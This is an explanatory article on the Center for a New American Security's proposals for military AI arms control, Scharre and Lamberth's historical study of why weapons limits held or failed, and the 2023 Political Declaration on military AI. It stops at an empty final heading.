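# The Center for a New American Security on AI arms control, and the Political Declaration on military AI

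## CNAS and its proposals for military AI up to 2021

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a research institute in Washington that studies US defence and foreign policy. Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in 2007, and its people have moved in and out of senior posts at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House. Since at least 2015, a small group of its authors has studied whether rival states can limit their armed forces' use of artificial intelligence, and what lesser steps those states might take.

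CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its publications express only their authors' views. CNAS speakers at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva described how humans control existing weapons but left governments to decide whether "meaningful human control" should become a standard (CNAS, 2015).

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who is now CNAS's executive vice president, has done most of the centre's work on AI. He led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, directed the centre's Ethical Autonomy project and later joined the Pentagon, where he helped shape the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023). Scharre and Megan Lamberth, a former associate fellow at the centre, wrote a 2022 study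 of past limits on weapons. The proposals come from insiders, and Scharre in particular was often assessing a policy he had helped write.

### Arms control and its neighbours

Arms control is restraint by states, agreed or tacit, on developing, producing, deploying or using a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort its forms by the stage at which they apply. Nonproliferation agreements, such as the one on nuclear weapons, block access to the underlying technology. Under a ban, a state may have the technology but may not build or stockpile the weapon, as with the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions. Numerical limits let states build the weapon but cap how many they hold in peacetime. Rules of use govern only how armies use the weapon in war.

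Arms control measures also differ in legal form. A political declaration is a public statement of commitments that, unlike a treaty, is not legally binding. Tacit restraint involves no written agreement; each side holds back as long as the other does. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, give the example of apparent US and Soviet restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.

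A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of accident or misreading through dialogue, notification or an agreed code of behaviour, without changing arsenals. An early example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments wanted to avoid starting a war by accident, though either might still choose to start one.

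### What the words "autonomous weapon" cover

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, from sorting recruits to early warning to guiding a missile. The term is broader than "autonomous weapon system", which means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, distinguished semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether targets are chosen before or after activation. A person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target or group of targets before activating it. For example, the American CBU-105 bomb, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, released 40 small munitions that each found an armoured vehicle within a group a person had picked. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself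 after a person activates it. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one.

By that test, autonomous weapons are decades old. Yet in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued that such weapons, with rare exceptions, did not exist yet. Their reason was that campaigners were worried about future machines. They found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems that can fire on their own, under human supervision, when an attack comes too fast for people to respond. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they gave three conditions for human control: operators decide consciously, they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and good design, testing and training keep the weapon controllable.

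Diplomats in Geneva had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of force and that the laws of war apply in full. The US government (2020) called the latter principle foundational. The diplomats had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and by March 2021 they had held only five of the 25 meeting days planned for 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic.

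### Competition without an arms race

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global AI arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Scharre (2021) replied in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (*Texas National Security Review*) that the competition under way does not meet the usual scholarly definition of an arms race. Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at once, driven by the rivalry itself. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal, whereas in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 25. For comparison, Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for US defence research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of over $700 billion.

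That figure is a share of the Pentagon's budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. But even if the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, this would have added less than one percentage point to its overall budget growth. The conclusion holds for 2020, though it rests on one country's numbers, and Scharre concedes that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships.

Scharre thought "security dilemma" was the better description. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes its rivals less safe, and they respond. He feared that if one side automated decisions to act faster, the other would have to automate to keep up, until combat moved too fast for people to control or end it. High-speed trading programs have created a similar problem in stock markets, where they contribute to sudden crashes. Market regulators impose automatic halts on trading,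 but no regulator can impose a halt on states at war.

He also feared a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries skip tests to field a system before a rival does. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members in April 2000. The case is good evidence that militaries skip safety tests, but weaker evidence that foreign competition makes them do it, since the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

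Scharre first called for better testing of the Pentagon's own systems. He also wanted the US government to spend visibly on AI safety, because spending convinces rivals more than words do, and to stop talking about an arms race. Cooperation with adversaries came after these domestic measures, and he did not promise that Russia or China would act in good faith.

### The January 2021 report

Horowitz and Scharre had worked out the cooperative measures some months earlier, in a January 2021 report. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) had already suggested confidence-building measures as a model for managing the risks of military AI. The 2021 report discussed each measure and its drawbacks. Horowitz and Scharre drew on workshops from 2019 and 2020, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and presented the measures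 as ideas for study, not as recommendations.

They worried both about AI that fails and about AI that works. Working AI could speed up combat until humans can no longer control it. It could also shift military strength from hardware to software, which rivals find harder to assess, though AI-aided intelligence might make assessment easier. Leaders who expect to lose fewer soldiers might take bigger risks.

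Military AI could fail because machine learning needs many examples, and there are almost none of a rare event like a nuclear attack. Systems that did well in the laboratory could break down when conditions changed. A human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but the autonomous systems of 2021 would follow their programming even after the rules had stopped making sense. If such a system lost its communications link, nobody could recall it after a ceasefire. If it opened fire, the other side could not tell whether it had done so on orders or by accident. AI has since become much better at interpreting loose instructions, which weakens the argument that these systems lack common sense. However capable the system is, it can still lose its communications link, and the other side can still be unsure whether an attack was intended.

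Some missions were inherently dangerous, especially nuclear ones. Early-warning systems have a history of false alarms, and people tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

The report contains thirteen measures. These ten are the more modest ones.

| Measure | What it asks of states | Precedent named | Weakness the authors state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting norms | Publish principles for responsible military AI | The Pentagon's AI principles of 2020 | They ring hollow if conduct contradicts them |
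| Academic ("Track II") dialogues | Let outside experts from rival countries meet | Talks already under way | They commit no government to anything |
| Military-to-military dialogues | Open a private channel for questions about deployments | None | Hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | Agree on written rules, which need not bind in law | Cyber talks, as a warning | Vague text may sap momentum, disputes may split the talks, and cheats gain over honest states |
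| Public stress on testing | Have leaders insist on testing, and fund it | None | It may discourage experiment; some states may not mean it |
| Openness about testing | Publish the process, not the system's capabilities | US policy on legal reviews of weapons | Rivals learn to build better systems |
| Testing standards | Settle on common international standards | Civilian AI standards | Nobody can enforce or verify them |
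| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Let scientists from rival states work together | The Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975 | Results may help a rival's military |
| Marking autonomous systems | Show the degree of autonomy by paint, lights or radio | A fighter tipping its wing to show its missiles | States may deceive, and observers may misread |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain zones | None | The riskiest zones are those where states dispute the territory |

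The paper acknowledges that the testing measures, if they succeed, would make an adversary's weapons work better. It leaves each government to judge whether a reliable enemy drone is worse than an erratic one.

### An incidents agreement for machines

The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships, arranged ways to communicate naval movements, and set up regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre also refer to the older prize law, which governed warships and privateers when captains were months from any orders. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave near other countries' forces. It could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and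 a hotline for incidents.

Arms control for military AI faces a serious obstacle because outsiders cannot inspect the code in a drone. A rule on how the drone behaves is easier to verify, since anyone nearby can watch what it does. A state could start alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon, and if every state followed this rule, no autonomous ship would fire first.

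The paper gives reasons for doubt. States abandon rules that are too burdensome to keep. In the First World War, submarines could not obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between them continued. That record is probably a better guide than the 1972 agreement, since China is now the rival that matters most. Observers also can't learn much about what software would do in a crisis from its good behaviour on an ordinary day. More hopefully, the paper cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, who in February 2020 called for confidence-building measures that covered military AI and drew on the 1972 agreement.

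### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch

Horowitz and Scharre propose that the nuclear powers agree to keep every nuclear launch decision under human control. That would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built something close to one, called Perimeter, which left the final decision to a relatively junior officer. American generals had already spoken against a dead hand. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea in 2019.

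The authors acknowledge that a dead hand can make strategic sense, which is a drawback for the pledge. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may feel safer if retaliation is certain, and without that assurance it may be quicker to launch on a false alarm. Such a government might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. The authors reply that cheating would do the other parties little harm, because most states would sign only if the pledge matched what they already did. For the same reason, the pledge would change few countries' practice in the short run. Its value lies in reassurance and in making it more embarrassing for a state to change course later.

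Their last measure would ban uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers, submarines and other recoverable platforms, but still allow one-way weapons such as missiles. They knew of no state deploying such a platform in 2021, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Some states might want uncrewed platforms because they can stay hidden or aloft for long periods. The report excludes arms control from its scope, but this measure fits its own definition of arms control as an agreement to forgo fielding a weapon.

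### Objections at the March 2021 event

On 5 March 2021 Scharre and Horowitz discussed these ideas at a public CNAS event, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*. They spoke with Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had reviewed their report, and Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, had published its final report that week and taken up several of the same measures. Scharre disclosed that he and Horowitz had advised the commission.

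Toner said it was an "open secret" that machine learning did well at recommending films and very badly where mistakes matter, and that Washington would do better to tell Russia and China plainly that nobody's systems were ready. Horowitz answered that the Pentagon understood the problem better than outsiders supposed, and pointed to the unsafe systems it had not deployed. This is weak evidence, because slow procurement would also have kept those systems out of use. Scharre leaned towards Toner's view, saying that the message he heard from senior leaders was to go faster and sort out testing later. Horowitz then granted that the United States would lose nothing by being open about the limits.

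Vignard doubted that governments would agree on anything binding. Prospects for every kind of disarmament were "slim", partly because of relations between the major powers and partly because some states refused to negotiate online. Vignard thought the delay might push like-minded countries towards a ban negotiated outside the UN. Vignard expected the states most advanced in AI to reject such a process, and asked what measures would then fill the gap.

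All four favoured a public pledge that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre called it the bare minimum. If rivals could not agree on that, even in a statement without legal force, he did not see how they would agree on anything harder. An audience member asked how anyone would check compliance. Horowitz pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification regime and still supports a strong norm, though he thought the lack of verification had perhaps made violations more likely. Vignard said that waiting for a technical solution would take years.

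Asked whether experts in Beijing or Moscow were having the same debate, Scharre drew on nearly two years of unofficial talks with Chinese military experts, according to the full CNAS transcript. He said they gave less weight to law and ethics than Americans did and were sceptical of binding rules, but cared a great deal about keeping control of their own weapons. If he is right, the United States and China share an interest in control, and measures that protect it have better prospects than measures that appeal to humanitarian law.

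Horowitz said he had at times been sceptical of formal arms control for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology, and nobody had arms control for electricity. The comparison is an argument against a ban on all military AI, but it does not settle whether states can ban or restrict particular weapons that use AI, as they have banned chemical weapons.

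## The 2022 study: why some weapons limits held and others failed

Horowitz's comparison with electricity left open which AI uses states might still agree to limit. In October 2022, Scharre and Lamberth took up that question by examining why some of more than 40 attempts to limit weapons had held, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They concluded that states probably cannot ban all military AI but may be able to limit particular uses. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, paid for part of the work. The *Texas National Security Review* published a version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in spring 2023.

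### Two earlier lists

Scharre and Lamberth started from the work of two legal scholars. Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, identified six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon. Effectiveness matters most. States rarely give up a weapon that reaches enemies they could not reach before, or one that can win a war. Incendiary weapons, for example, can reach troops in trenches and bunkers, and remain lawful against soldiers despite long campaigns to outlaw them.

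The evidence on novelty is mixed, since states accepted early limits on aerial bombing but resisted them on submarines. Deployment makes a weapon harder to ban because armies do not like to lose what they already rely on. A weapon is medically compatible if field hospitals can treat its wounds with their usual methods. States have been more willing to ban weapons that are not, such as those whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Watts's other two traits are disruptiveness, meaning the threat a weapon poses to the existing military or social order, and notoriety, which campaigners can increase.

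Rebecca Crootof looked only at bans. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Crootof listed eight factors: whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, whether it has proved useful, whether it is the only way to achieve some goal, whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether earlier rules exist, whether campaigners and the public care, and how many and which states join.

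Scharre and Lamberth regrouped these factors under desirability (what states want) and feasibility (what they can manage). They also added two factors that neither list contains: whether armed forces can obey a rule in practice, and whether rivals can check that they do.

### Desirability and feasibility

Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness. Military value is high if the weapon is effective, does something no other weapon can do, or gives a decisive advantage in battle. Horribleness covers cruel injuries and harm to civilians, but also the risk that a weapon will destabilise a crisis or set off an arms race, and the threat it poses to people in power. Desirability also depends on reciprocity, since a government that holds back usually does so because it fears the same treatment in return.

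Feasibility has four parts:

- **Clarity.** Everyone must know what the agreement forbids. The best limits have what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a line so simple that enemies can settle on it even without talking, such as "no gas".
- **Ability to comply.** Armed forces must be able to obey the rule in real fighting, and not break it by accident.
- **Verification.** Each state needs some means of telling whether the others are keeping the agreement. Inspectors, satellites and plain observation all count.
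- **Number of states.** An agreement is easier if it needs few members, but it has to include the states that make or use the weapon.

Earlier agreements help too. Ancient taboos on poison contributed to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the 1997 landmine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible.

Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt to limit a weapon as successful if states actually refrained from developing, building, deploying or using it. They treat success as a matter of degree, and a temporary limit can still count.

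### Crossbows and guns

Two popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians, in 1097 and 1139. The crossbow let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight, and Scharre and Lamberth think this was the real objection to it. Rulers who disliked the weapon still hurried to add crossbowmen to their armies, and by the end of the twelfth century it was widely used.

Japan, by contrast, went almost without guns for about 250 years. Tens of thousands of its soldiers had carried them when it invaded Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu took control in 1603, the new government moved the gunsmiths to one city and paid them whether or not they made anything. It ordered at most a few hundred guns a year, in a country with half a million samurai.

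Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on Japan's lack of enemies than on samurai culture, which favoured the sword. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but dropped the rule in 1543 when he went to war with France. Japan faced no such threat until 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry's American warships arrived with 64-pound guns. Japan's coastal cannon were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

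Scharre and Lamberth call Japan's weapons restriction one of the most successful ever. It is a poor precedent for agreements between rivals, because Japan's government was disarming its own country and had no rival to agree with.

### Gas, nuclear weapons and the bombing of cities

Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to military value. Nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage that nothing else can match. Gas, by contrast, killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

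By the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and they used almost none in battle. Britain and Germany also tried at first to spare each other's cities, but that restraint collapsed after German bombers lost their way on the night of 24 August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

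Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether a limit held depended largely on how clear it was. The limit on gas was clear because an army either used it or did not. The limits on bombing were a matter of degree, since crews could attack military targets near cities but could not bomb accurately enough to hit only those targets. Leaders could also keep gas locked in depots, while bomber crews flew missions and made mistakes.

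This comparison is the study's best evidence that clarity matters in its own right, because the same governments had both weapons available in the same war. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of clarity, because air forces valued their bombers for many other purposes and would not have given them up to make the rule simpler.

### Submarines and blinding lasers

Prize law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. Submarines could not safely obey these rules, and they had no room for the crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine that was plainly chasing them, and in January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

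States repeated the same rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936. In 1939 Germany again followed them at first, but made exceptions within weeks. The United States did not try to follow them, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people briefly, which have a similar effect in battle. Watts points out that no state had deployed a blinding laser by 1995, although the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development, mainly for use against enemy optics. By July 2024, 110 states had ratified the protocol, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

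Scharre and Lamberth do not score their cases one criterion at a time. Doing so for these two, with some inference about reprisals and verification, gives this result:

| Criterion | Blinding lasers | Submarine attacks on merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, since armies can dazzle instead | High, since they could cut off an enemy's supplies |
| Horribleness | High: states saw permanent blinding as needless suffering | High: the sinking of the *Lusitania* in 1915 killed more than 1,000 people |
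| Fear of reprisal | Real: many armies could reply in kind | Weak: Britain was already blockading Germany |
| Clarity | High: no lasers designed to blind | Low: the same attack was legal with a warning and illegal without one |
| Ability to comply | High: armies need only not build the weapon | Low: obeying the rule exposed the submarine |
| Verification | No inspections, but injuries would show | No inspections, but survivors could report what happened |
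| States needed | Many | A few naval powers |
| Outcome | Held | Failed in both world wars |

Submarines do about as well as blinding lasers on verification and better on the number of states, but lasers do much better on military value, clarity and ability to comply. Those three factors are hard to separate, because states' low interest in blinding lasers was part of the reason they could write a simple ban and obey it easily.

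### The general findings

Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans hold better than rules about use. A 1980 protocol let armies lay landmines if they took certain precautions, such as fencing or marking minefields near towns. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Total bans can have exceptions too. The cluster munitions treaty defines the weapon in a way that let Australia keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked despite their complicated rules. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime.

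*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws the opposite lesson, partly from the 1996 revision of those landmine rules. It argues that China, Russia and the United States are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. All three stayed out of the 1997 landmine ban, so the choice may be between a firm rule for willing states and a looser one that includes the major powers.

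Legal status seems to matter little to whether a limit holds. States broke binding treaties on gas and on the bombing of undefended cities. But the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985, still limits exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. This is encouraging for political declarations, though the Australia Group is an easy case because its members already want to keep the technology from others and so have little reason to cheat.

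Fear of reprisal sustains restraint in war. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. Evidence from outside Lamberth and Scharre's own cases also supports this. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, and found that when one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after an enemy had violated it.

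The study's last finding is that early bans should address what a weapon is for and leave out technical details, which soon go out of date. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas from projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters and said, correctly, that the text allowed it. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets covered those under 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire explosive rounds below that weight, but they have generally kept to the ban's purpose by not using bullets meant to explode inside the body. The laser protocol avoids the problem by not specifying a laser's power. However, bans based on intent are harder to verify, because outsiders can measure a weapon's weight more easily than they can determine its purpose.

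### What the history implies for AI

"No AI" would not work as a focal point because people disagree about what counts as AI, and much of its military use has little to do with weapons, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. Scharre and Lamberth compare such a rule to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Under that pledge, states would have had to decide whether a civilian railway could carry troops.

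But states of that period did limit particular products of industry, banning gas shells without restricting chemistry as a whole. Where the limits failed, it was because diplomats had misjudged how armed forces would use submarines and aircraft, not because they could not define them. In 1907, delegates banned the bombing of "undefended" cities without foreseeing that air defences would hardly stop a bomber. Scharre and Lamberth infer that states might limit narrow uses of AI, as they once banned bullets designed to explode in the body without banning all explosive shells. They also advise patience, since the leading powers met on arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results.

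AI as a whole does badly on nearly every criterion. Armed forces expect it to be very valuable, many states can obtain it, and nobody can tell from the outside what software a drone is running. Scharre and Lamberth propose four partial remedies for this last problem. They suggest examining nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity, but they do not assess any specific use against all the criteria. The 2021 proposal to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch would do fairly well. It needs only nine states, the rule is simple, and most nuclear powers seem to have little wish to break it. However, it would be hard to verify because rivals cannot watch each other's command systems.

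Other scholars have reached similar conclusions about a general ban. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen wrote in November 2025 that AI weapons are "too diffuse to ban outright, too consequential to ignore".

### How far the method can be trusted

Scharre and Lamberth drew their criteria from the same cases the criteria are supposed to explain, as did Watts, so a good fit is unsurprising. The ratings of success come from Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis, and other scholars might rate the cases differently. Scharre and Lamberth count the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as largely successful, while Trabucco uses it to show how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak.

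Hindsight also affects judgements of military value. In 1915 Germany hoped gas would break the stalemate in the First World War, but gas now looks like a weapon of little use because it did not decide the war. Anyone rating an AI weapon today must likewise judge it without knowing how useful it will prove.

A further problem with the finding on total bans is that these simple bans may last because they cover weapons that few states want. States agree to a total ban mostly when they can do without the weapon, and write rules of use when they cannot. Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899 and Britain proposed it again in 1921–22, but other powers refused both times. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that total bans on submarines and aircraft might have worked, but these refusals suggest that states would never have agreed to them.

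Even when states show restraint, an agreement may not be the cause. States have put no weapons on the moon, as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires, but they had little reason to put any there. Watts similarly cautions that states are unlikely to build weapons that plainly break the laws of war, so if such a weapon is never deployed, that may reflect disapproval that already existed.

A forecast is a better test of the six traits. In 2016 Watts applied them to autonomous weapons and judged that states were unlikely to accept a meaningful treaty soon, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later the major powers were still resisting binding rules. The forecast was right, but it was a safe one because states rarely agree to limit any weapon.

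### What became of the successes

Several of the limits that Scharre and Lamberth rated as successful in 2022 have since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Scharre and Lamberth had warned that China's nuclear build-up could complicate further cuts by the two countries.

The Mine Ban Treaty had 164 members in 2022, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving it. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention that March. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions extensively in 2023, and the United States sent Ukraine more of them. None of the three had joined the convention, whose members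 finished destroying their declared stockpiles that year.

These reversals partly fit the framework, because mines became more valuable to countries that feared a Russian invasion, and military value is the factor Scharre and Lamberth weight most heavily. They had noted that Finland and Ukraine talked in 2014 about leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and that the war in Ukraine might lead others to reconsider. But the withdrawals count against their finding on total bans, because the treaty was a total ban with a simple headline rule, and members still left once they felt threatened.

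### Timing and process

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), by Wan, Tefera and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, takes a different approach to the same history. It sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how states check compliance. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so its categories are rough.

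Wan and colleagues argue that rivals built the best verification systems because, at the time, undetected cheating could have ruined either side and neither had another way to detect it. They regard agreements without oversight as fragile, but Scharre and Lamberth point to some that lasted, such as the ban on expanding bullets. The Uppsala figures don't settle this disagreement, because they count the agreements of each kind but don't measure how long they lasted. The two treaties whose collapse Wan and colleagues cite, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, both included inspections.

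Their other lesson is about process. The states that negotiated the cluster munitions ban agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no country had a veto, and let campaigners take part. Wan and colleagues want a coalition to do the same for autonomous weapons before armed forces come to depend on them. Scharre and Lamberth also blame the consensus rule in Geneva for weak agreements, and they agree that weapons are easier to ban before they enter service. This process produced a treaty on cluster munitions, but the major military powers did not join it.

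A coalition would also have to decide what to ban. Wan and colleagues open with a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 168 people according to Iranian authorities. Citing a *Military Times* investigation, they say the strike probably happened because Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses to process intelligence, had old data that still listed the school as a military site. If so, AI contributed to the deaths by informing the people who chose the target, and a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not have covered that use.

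## The 2023 Political Declaration and its fate to 2026

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It sets out good practices for every military use of AI, including in missiles, payroll and software that helps people choose targets. It is not legally binding and does not ban any weapon.

### From Pentagon policy to The Hague

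The Declaration grew out of the Pentagon's own rules. In 2020 the department adopted the principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2022 it published a plan for applying them, and on 25 January 2023 it updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, describes the Declaration as an international version of these documents and of NATO's similar principles.

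Horowitz had a major role in updating the directive. In a 2024 CSIS interview, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy*, he stressed that it prohibits no weapon. It adds a review for autonomous weapons, with exemptions for some uses, such as defending a base against many missiles at once. Several undersecretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before development and again before the military fields it. Horowitz called the update mostly "good governance". Outsiders suspected the Pentagon of secretly building killer robots, and some officials wrongly thought the directive banned autonomous weapons.

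The State Department unveiled the Declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. There, 57 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on a more general "call to action". The hosts had not invited Russia. No other government publicly joined the Declaration that day, and the United States had still announced no endorsers by October.

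### What endorsing states agree to do

The State Department issued a revised text in November 2023, after negotiating the wording with other governments. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces that text with a commentary. Only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had worked on the Declaration. Chris Jenks was an Army legal adviser. The February version, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, had twelve practices, ten of which became the ten measures in the November text.

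| Measure | What states should do | Change from February |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adoption | Have their armed forces adopt and apply the principles | States need not publish principles of their own |
| B. Law | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful; consider using AI to protect civilians | The point about civilians is new |
| C. Senior oversight | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | The word "all" before such systems has gone |
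| D. Bias | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | "Deliberate" became "proactive" |
| E. Care | Have relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" has gone |
| F. Auditing | Use methods, data and documents that their own defence staff can understand and audit | Transparency to those staff is new |
| G. Training | Teach people who use or approve a system what it can and cannot do | The warning about automation bias, or over-trusting a machine, is new |
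| H. Defined uses | Give each system explicit uses and engineer it for them | None |
| I. Testing | Test systems rigorously throughout their life, and check that self-learning ones stay safe | Monitoring became one example of how to check |
| J. Safeguards | Guard against failures, for example by being able to switch a system off | The off switch went from a design goal to an example |

The commentary clarifies some of the vaguer measures. Under measure F, states owe transparency only to their own defence staff, so a rival learns nothing from it. The word "unintended" in measure D allows deliberate bias, such as software that favours air-defence officers for promotion because the army is short of them. Testing and safeguards should be stricter where a failure would do more harm.

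Endorsers also made six commitments. They will apply the measures, publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out. They will support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to one another, improve the measures over time, and promote them to other countries.

Some form of the word "appropriate" appears in six of the Declaration's ten measures. Each government decides what is appropriate, and the text provides for no inspections. The broad wording made the Declaration easier to sign, but it also makes violations hard to show.

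### The missing nuclear clause

The most important change was the removal of a February proposal by the United States that states keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Michael Depp, a research associate at CNAS, wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that many of the states that signed were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would make the weapons look legitimate (*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, 2024).

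The deletion did not change American policy. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already required human involvement, and Britain, France and the United States had said the same in a joint statement. Scharre and Horowitz had called for a pledge like this in 2021, and Depp thought Washington should take the clause to the five permanent members of the Security Council, then to India, Israel and Pakistan. That makes sense because the pledge matters only if nuclear powers make it, and most of the Declaration's endorsers have no nuclear weapons. But the clause was also the closest the February text came to a focal point like "no gas".

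Depp judged the other changes to be improvements or very minor, which seems too generous. Measure E no longer includes "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, although measure G still refers to users' judgement. The weaker wording on switching systems off also matters. Depp wrote that the new text abandoned a commitment to further discussion, but the text only moved it to the list of six commitments. It did drop a line asking states to discuss how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI.

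### Horowitz's part, and CNAS's

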